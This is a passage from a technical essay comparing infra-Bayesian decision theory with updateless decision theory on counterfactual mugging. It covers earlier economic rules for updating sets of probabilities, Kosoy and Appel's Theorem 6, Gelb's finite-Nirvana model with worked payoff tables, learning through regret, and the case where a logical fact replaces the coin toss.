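Another commenter doubted that dynamic consistency matters so much, because the best-known arguments for it involve an agent that loses money while returning to roughly where it started. Kosoy replied that there was no need to weaken a requirement that the theory already met. This is reasonable for someone building the theory, but it doesn't give an agent facing Omega a reason to pay.

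### Earlier rules for sets of probabilities

Economists studied how to update sets of probabilities long before infra-Bayesianism, for reasons unrelated to predictors. Their main difficulty is that dynamic consistency conflicts with what they call consequentialism, the principle that preferences after an event should not depend on what would have happened otherwise. An agent with a single prior can satisfy both in ordinary problems. Galanis (2019) states in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that ambiguity-sensitive preferences must violate one or the other.

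Hanany and Klibanoff show the conflict with a puzzle adapted from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions, and the agent considers every probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12. It can bet on black or on red, and a winning bet earns 1. If the ball is yellow, both bets earn nothing in the first game and 1 in the second. Before the draw, a maximin agent prefers black in the first game, where the worst-case expected payoffs are 1/3 for black and 1/4 for red. It prefers red in the second, where they are 7/12 for black and 2/3 for red. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the worst cases become 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red in both games, so in the second game it abandons its plan to bet on red. Kosoy and Appel's rule would prevent this by adding the probability of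 yellow to b in the second game, which restores the values of 7/12 for black and 2/3 for red.

Some researchers defend updating every distribution separately, so the version of counterfactual mugging without b is a serious alternative. Pires derives that rule in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) from axioms that include consequentialism. She argues that a cautious agent should not discard a distribution unless it is sure that the distribution is wrong. An agent that followed her rule would refuse to pay Omega even with Nirvana in place.

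Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) proposed something closer to b. As Pires describes it, the agent replaces whatever it would have received had the event not occurred with an outcome it picks, and holds that outcome fixed while comparing its options. They suggested the best possible prize, which suits a pessimist because it makes the event that did occur a disappointment. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would imagine receiving $10,000 in the reward branch whether it paid or refused. It would refuse, because it would value paying at $4,950 and refusing at $5,000.

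Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism to keep consistency. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, and which ones it keeps depends on the plan it chose and the options it had. This keeps the chosen plan optimal but may not preserve the ranking of the other plans. They prove that no rule can always preserve the whole ranking if it leaves the agent with an ordinary set of probabilities. Kosoy and Appel's rule preserves it because the updated beliefs also contain b. The underlying idea is older. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a 1992 rule by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler in which the agent compares its options while holding fixed what its original plan would have given it elsewhere.

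So there are good reasons to track b that have nothing to do with Omega, but they do not show that an agent should pay. Hanany and Klibanoff's consistency axiom compares only plans that have the same payoffs if the event the agent updates on does not occur. They defend this limit with the example of someone who splits a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one event has occurred, the bettor would prefer to have staked everything on it, and it would be absurd to call that preference inconsistent. In counterfactual mugging, a payer receives $10,000 in the reward branch and a refuser receives nothing, so the axiom does not apply and the agent can refuse without violating it.

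The encoding with Nirvana changes this because it treats Omega's prediction as another unknown fact about the world. The payoff in the reward branch then depends on the prediction and not on what the agent does. Paying and refusing therefore have the same payoffs in that branch, and consistency requires an agent that planned to pay to do so. (Hanany and Klibanoff assume finite payoffs and let agents mix their options, so this argument applies the idea behind their axiom, not their theorem.) With the Nirvana-free belief function, the two plans again have different payoffs in the reward branch. In that case the agent pays only because Kosoy and Appel extend consistency to plans that differ in this way, and someone who thinks it rational to refuse Omega has no reason to accept the extension.

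## How the result compares with choosing a policy in updateless decision theory

An infra-Bayesian agent pays Omega because its update preserves its ranking of policies from before the toss. A UDT agent also acts on a ranking made before the toss, so the two agents make the same choice whenever their rankings agree. Kosoy and Appel showed when the rankings agree in Theorem 6 of their 2020 work.

### Theorem 6

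The theorem starts from a set S of policy-dependent environments, in which the next observation can depend on the agent's whole policy. The predictor may be perfect or noisy, and an environment with no predictor also qualifies, as one that ignores the policy. For each policy π, we collect the distributions over histories that π produces in the members of S and give each of them b = 0. After some technical tidying, the result is an acausal hypothesis Θ, and for every utility function U

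argmax_π inf_{e ∈ S} E[U | π, e] = argmax_π E_Θ(π)(U).

The right-hand side is the infra-Bayesian choice. If S has only one member, the left-hand side is the policy with the highest expected utility in that environment, which is what UDT recommends. If S has several members, the left-hand side is the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across them, which Kosoy and Appel call maximin UDT. Counterfactual mugging with a known coin and a reliable Omega needs only one environment, so the infra-Bayesian choice matches UDT's exactly.

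Most of this follows from how Θ is built. A policy's value under Θ is the minimum over the distributions just collected, and the left-hand side uses the same minimum. The tidying multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number and shifts it by another, so it can't change how the policies rank. The harder part of the proof is to show that Θ meets all the conditions for a hypothesis, so that an agent can update on it and keep to its plan.

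In S, Omega's payment can already depend on the agent's policy, and both theories then look for the best policy, so Theorem 6 is not independent evidence that UDT is right. Kosoy and Appel show that an agent can choose as UDT does and still update on what it sees.

The theorem gives an acausal hypothesis. An agent limited to pseudocausal hypotheses can handle fewer problems, because an agent that is mispredicted must have some chance of exposing the mistake. Appel's rule of thumb is that perfect predictors cause trouble when a policy makes a good situation worse so that it can arise, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. They cause none when a policy makes a bad situation worse so that it never arises, as when someone refuses to pay blackmailers who write only to people who would pay. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal, so even the more limited agent can handle it.

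### Where the theories differ

| | UDT | Infra-Bayesian decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent evaluates | Whole policies, by expected utility under a fixed prior | Whole policies at first and continuations later, by worst-case expected utility |
| What it does after an observation | Carries out the chosen policy, with its weights on possible worlds unchanged | Cuts down m, adds to b and can choose again, with the same ranking |
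| Uncertainty without probabilities | Has no place for it | Uses a set of distributions and takes the minimum |
| Problems covered | Any in which the agent can work out what each policy would lead to | With acausal hypotheses, those in which far-future choices have little effect now; with pseudocausal ones, only those in which a false prediction might come to light |

UDT is more general in one respect. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent knows its own history, so they had not covered the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver has to choose at two identical exits without remembering whether he has passed the first. Dai's algorithm only needs an output for each input, so it still applies when the same input arrives twice.

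The third row matters most for counterfactual mugging. The rival No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat the two predictors as separate hypotheses and hold the same prior over them as a UDT agent. It then values a policy by averaging the policy's values under the two hypotheses, so it pays Omega in the same cases as the UDT agent, when No-mega's probability is below about 0.33.

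If the agent instead puts both predictors in a single set and assigns them no probabilities, a payer's worst case is meeting No-mega and a refuser's is meeting Omega. Both policies get $0 in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to pay.

A third agent gives Omega a probability of 60 percent and has no idea what happens otherwise. A UDT agent must divide the other 40 percent among specific possibilities. If it assigns all of it to No-mega, it refuses to pay, because refusing is worth $4,000 and paying is worth $2,970. If it assigns half to No-mega and half to worlds where nothing depends on its answer, it pays. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat the 40 percent as a hypothesis under which anything could happen. The worst case under that hypothesis is equally bad whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the choice, as Appel explained to readers worried about unconstrained Murphys. The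 agent pays, and would do so however small Omega's probability was. It doesn't have to invent odds, but No-mega can't affect its decision until it takes No-mega seriously enough to make it a separate hypothesis.

### Why not keep Bayesian beliefs and add UDT?

A reader of Larsen's distillation asked why, if Bayesian beliefs give bad results when combined with causal decision theory, we shouldn't combine them with UDT instead, and whether infra-Bayesianism's only advantage is that it is more beautiful. The reader has a point about counterfactual mugging as usually stated. The odds are known, so a Bayesian who follows UDT pays, and replacing the single prior with sets of distributions gains nothing.

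The reply was that the main advantage comes when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, which is the normal situation for a Bayesian agent in a large world. Kosoy explained in AXRP's episode 14 (2022) that averaging over a set of distributions does not help, because the agent then gets just the Bayesian guarantees, which hold only for environments that match its prior. In the earlier AXRP interview, she noted that an agent thinking about how to improve itself meets the same obstacle, since it cannot have a perfect model of itself.

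Another reader of the distillation doubted that last step, because a program can contain a compressed description of itself, so a model of a world that includes the agent need not be bigger than the agent. But the case for infra-Bayesianism does not depend on self-reference. Kosoy pointed out to Shah that an environment can be too complex for an agent to model even when the two are cleanly separate, and that it must be too complex if it contains other agents at least as complex as the one modeling it.

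Kosoy makes a similar argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. No computer can run it. People often justify it by saying that the universe is simple, but justifying a version that a computer could run would also require the universe to be easy to compute, which Kosoy says is false. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties it can exploit.

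This is a good reason to want hypotheses that describe only part of the world. It is less clear whether infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave out enough detail to be practical. One commenter who relayed Kosoy's argument suspected that they would also need an unfeasible amount of detail for an agent to do well. If so, neither theory describes a mind that anyone could build, and the choice between them depends on which is the more useful idealisation.

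### Counterfactual mugging with a finite Nirvana

Brittany Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend in place of their own, treats counterfactual mugging without using infinite utility. Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0, paying $100 is a loss of 1, and neither receiving nor paying anything is a loss of 100/101, or about 0.990.

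In Gelb's model, the hidden state of the world contains Omega's prediction, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about that prediction. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the ordinary probabilities of the problem determine what it sees next. If it acts against the prediction, all the probability on that history vanishes. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so contradicting Omega is as good as receiving the best possible outcome. This works like Nirvana, but with the highest utility on the scale instead of infinite utility.

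| Agent's policy | Loss if Omega predicts "pays" | Loss if Omega predicts "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays, and the loss of 0.5 is the true expected loss of a payer. But Murphy chooses the correct prediction by a margin of only 0.005. With a slightly different coin, a false prediction would be worse for the payer, and the agent might no longer pay.

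Gelb works through only the fair coin, but it is easy to extend her model to others. Let q be the probability that Omega asks, and convert the losses back into dollars, so that contradicting a prediction is worth $10,000. A payer whom Omega predicts correctly can expect 10,000(1 − q) − 100q. A payer whom Omega takes for a refuser gets nothing in the reward branch and $10,000 for the contradiction in the asking branch, which is worth 10,000q. A refuser gets $0 if Omega is right and $10,000 if Omega is wrong. The worst cases are therefore

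pay: min{10,000(1 − q) − 100q, 10,000q}

refuse: 0.

If q is strictly between 0 and 1, 10,000q is positive, so the minimum for paying is positive exactly when 10,000(1 − q) − 100q is positive. That expression is also the value of paying under UDT. Under both theories, then, paying is better when q is below 100/101, refusing is better when q is above 100/101, and the two are equally good when q equals 100/101.

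They do not always agree on how much paying is worth.

| Probability that Omega asks | Value of paying under UDT | Value with finite Nirvana | Choice under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $9,899 | $100 | Pay |
| 0.1 | $8,990 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $4,950 | $4,950 | Pay |
| 0.995 | −$49.50 | −$49.50 | Refuse |

When q is below 100/201, or about 0.498, Murphy prefers to mispredict a payer, because the agent has too small a chance of proving Omega wrong. The agent still pays, since even the reduced value is better than nothing, but undervaluing the game can affect its other choices. Suppose q is 0.1 and someone offers the agent $2,000 before the toss to stay out of the game. A UDT agent refuses because playing is worth $8,990, but the infra-Bayesian agent values playing at $1,000 and accepts.

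Kosoy and Appel warned in 2020 that a finite Nirvana is not always strong enough to rule out false predictions. The problem is mild in counterfactual mugging because the agent still chooses correctly between paying and refusing. In Gelb's noisy version of transparent Newcomb, an agent that plays only once and sees the full box is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, although a UDT agent would take only one.

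### Learning to pay

Gelb proves that these errors shrink when the agent plays many times, for problems that satisfy her version of pseudocausality. The 2020 condition compared every pair of policies, but hers requires only that there be an optimal policy π\* such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π\* is also optimal. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, the optimal policy is to pay. The condition holds because refusing has a possible outcome, "asked and refuses", that is incompatible with paying. If Omega never asked, a refuser would receive nothing, which is also compatible with a policy of paying, and the condition would fail. The finite Nirvana also gives the wrong answer in this case, because paying and refusing tie at $0 while UDT prefers paying.

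Her theorem concerns an agent that faces the same pseudocausal problem repeatedly. As the agent comes to care about later rounds almost as much as earlier ones, the lowest worst-case loss in her model approaches the lowest loss in the real problem. Policies that are optimal in the model in this limit are also optimal in the real problem.

The reason is that any false prediction that makes the best policy do worse than it should has some chance of being contradicted, which removes part of the remaining probability weight. If q is 0.1, a payer loses a tenth of its remaining weight each time Murphy predicts that it will refuse, so only about half a percent is left after 50 such rounds. Since missing weight adds no loss, Murphy gains nothing by continuing. A few false predictions may still benefit Murphy, but they hardly affect the average over a long run.

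In Gelb's model, paying in one round does not make Omega more generous in the next. Each round has a new coin toss and a new prediction of what the agent will do in that round, and the agent's uncertainty about the prediction starts afresh. So even when the game is repeated, the agent still has to pay for the sake of a branch that did not occur.

To make learning precise, Kosoy and Appel use regret. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the gap between its worst-case value and that of the best policy for someone who already knew the hypothesis:

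R(π, Θ, U) = max_π\* [E_Θ(π\*)(U) − E_Θ(π)(U)].

An agent learns a family of hypotheses if its regret under each of them goes to zero as it becomes more patient. Kosoy and Appel prove that if any agent can learn a given family, then an agent that is optimal for a prior over that family will learn it too. So if repeated counterfactual mugging belongs to a learnable family, a sufficiently patient agent that starts out unsure whether Omega rewards payers will do about as well as one that always knew. If Omega does reward payers, the agent will pay in nearly every round of a long series.

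Not every family is learnable, because an agent may make an irreversible mistake when it tries something out. The exact conditions for learnability remain open. Counterfactual mugging is a favourable case because only the agent's memory carries over from one round to the next.

These results partly answer Kosoy and Appel's worry that their 2020 analysis was "cheating", because the agent no longer has to know that it is playing against Omega. It still needs a hypothesis describing Omega among those it considers, just as a UDT agent needs a suitable world program in its prior. Learning explains how an agent could come to give that hypothesis more weight, but not where the hypothesis comes from.

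The emphasis on learning also changes what we can conclude from the one-shot puzzle. In a discussion of logical uncertainty, one commenter argued that an agent in a truly isolated case has had no chance to learn, so any behaviour could be reasonable. The commenter added that the agent need not have met Omega before, since it could learn enough in other ways to recognise the situation. This is a fair point about agents that have to learn how to reason, but it does not settle the original puzzle, because Nesov stipulates that the agent knows the rules of the game. The dispute is about what the agent should do given that knowledge.

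Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory. Functional decision theory gives the best recommendation in all her examples, and the infra-Bayesian version falls short only in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. She says the infra-Bayesian version is well defined enough to run as code in an agent that learns from its environment. This is a real advantage, because functional decision theory doesn't specify how to work out what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output. But her model includes a separate state for every policy Omega might predict. Counterfactual mugging has only two policies, but in longer problems the number grows so fast that no program could list them all.

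### Statistics or logic

After Kosoy's first interview with Filan, a commenter objected that a theory limited to pseudocausal problems seems to track the statistics of environments rather than how they work inside. An agent using functional decision theory considers what follows logically from its algorithm giving a certain output, while an infra-Bayesian agent looks for a policy that does well across the distributions it considers possible. On this view, the infra-Bayesian agent's trouble with transparent Newcomb is a symptom of this focus on statistics, because the logical link between the agent's choice and the full box exists whether or not the agent ever sees that box.

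Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems. An agent that treated Omega as a black box would have to find the best behaviour by trial and error. She expects an infra-Bayesian agent to need much less experience, depending on how complicated the problem really is. The commenter accepted this but still thought the theory focused on the wrong thing. Kosoy conceded there was "some truth in that", since an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn and can't come from a "god-given system of logical relationships".

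The difference doesn't affect what the agent does in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, but it matters more when a logical fact replaces the coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to Nesov's original post, uses something like a distant digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and pays the $10,000 prize if it is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent considers both possibilities equally likely. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, the reward branch is a contradiction rather than something that might have happened.

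To pay even then, a UDT agent can't let the calculation change its weights. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains that the agent would need a prior over mathematical statements as well as physical worlds, and would have to keep it forever. It would then accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that the answer is 4.

The post describes this as startling but also considers what goes wrong if we reject it. Suppose an AI cannot calculate the digit and has to write a successor that can. The AI treats the digit like a fair coin toss, so it prefers a successor that pays. An AI that would refuse in the successor's place therefore has a reason to write a program that reasons differently from itself. The same instability led people to UDT.

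Infra-Bayesianism does not remove the difficulty. Kosoy has described agents that run calculations as experiments and treat the results as evidence, so the usual update rule applies. If an agent learned the digit of pi this way, the update would store $5,000 in b for a policy of paying, and the agent would pay. But the $5,000 would come from a world the agent now knows is impossible, so its hypothesis must have given that world weight from the start. The agent therefore needs a prior over mathematical statements, just as the UDT agent does. If it instead corrects its hypotheses whenever it proves something, without recording anything in b, it refuses to pay.

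The case for refusing is also stronger here than with an ordinary coin. Kosoy's exception for a later self that has run more computations applies to an agent that has calculated the digit, but not to one that has only seen a coin land.
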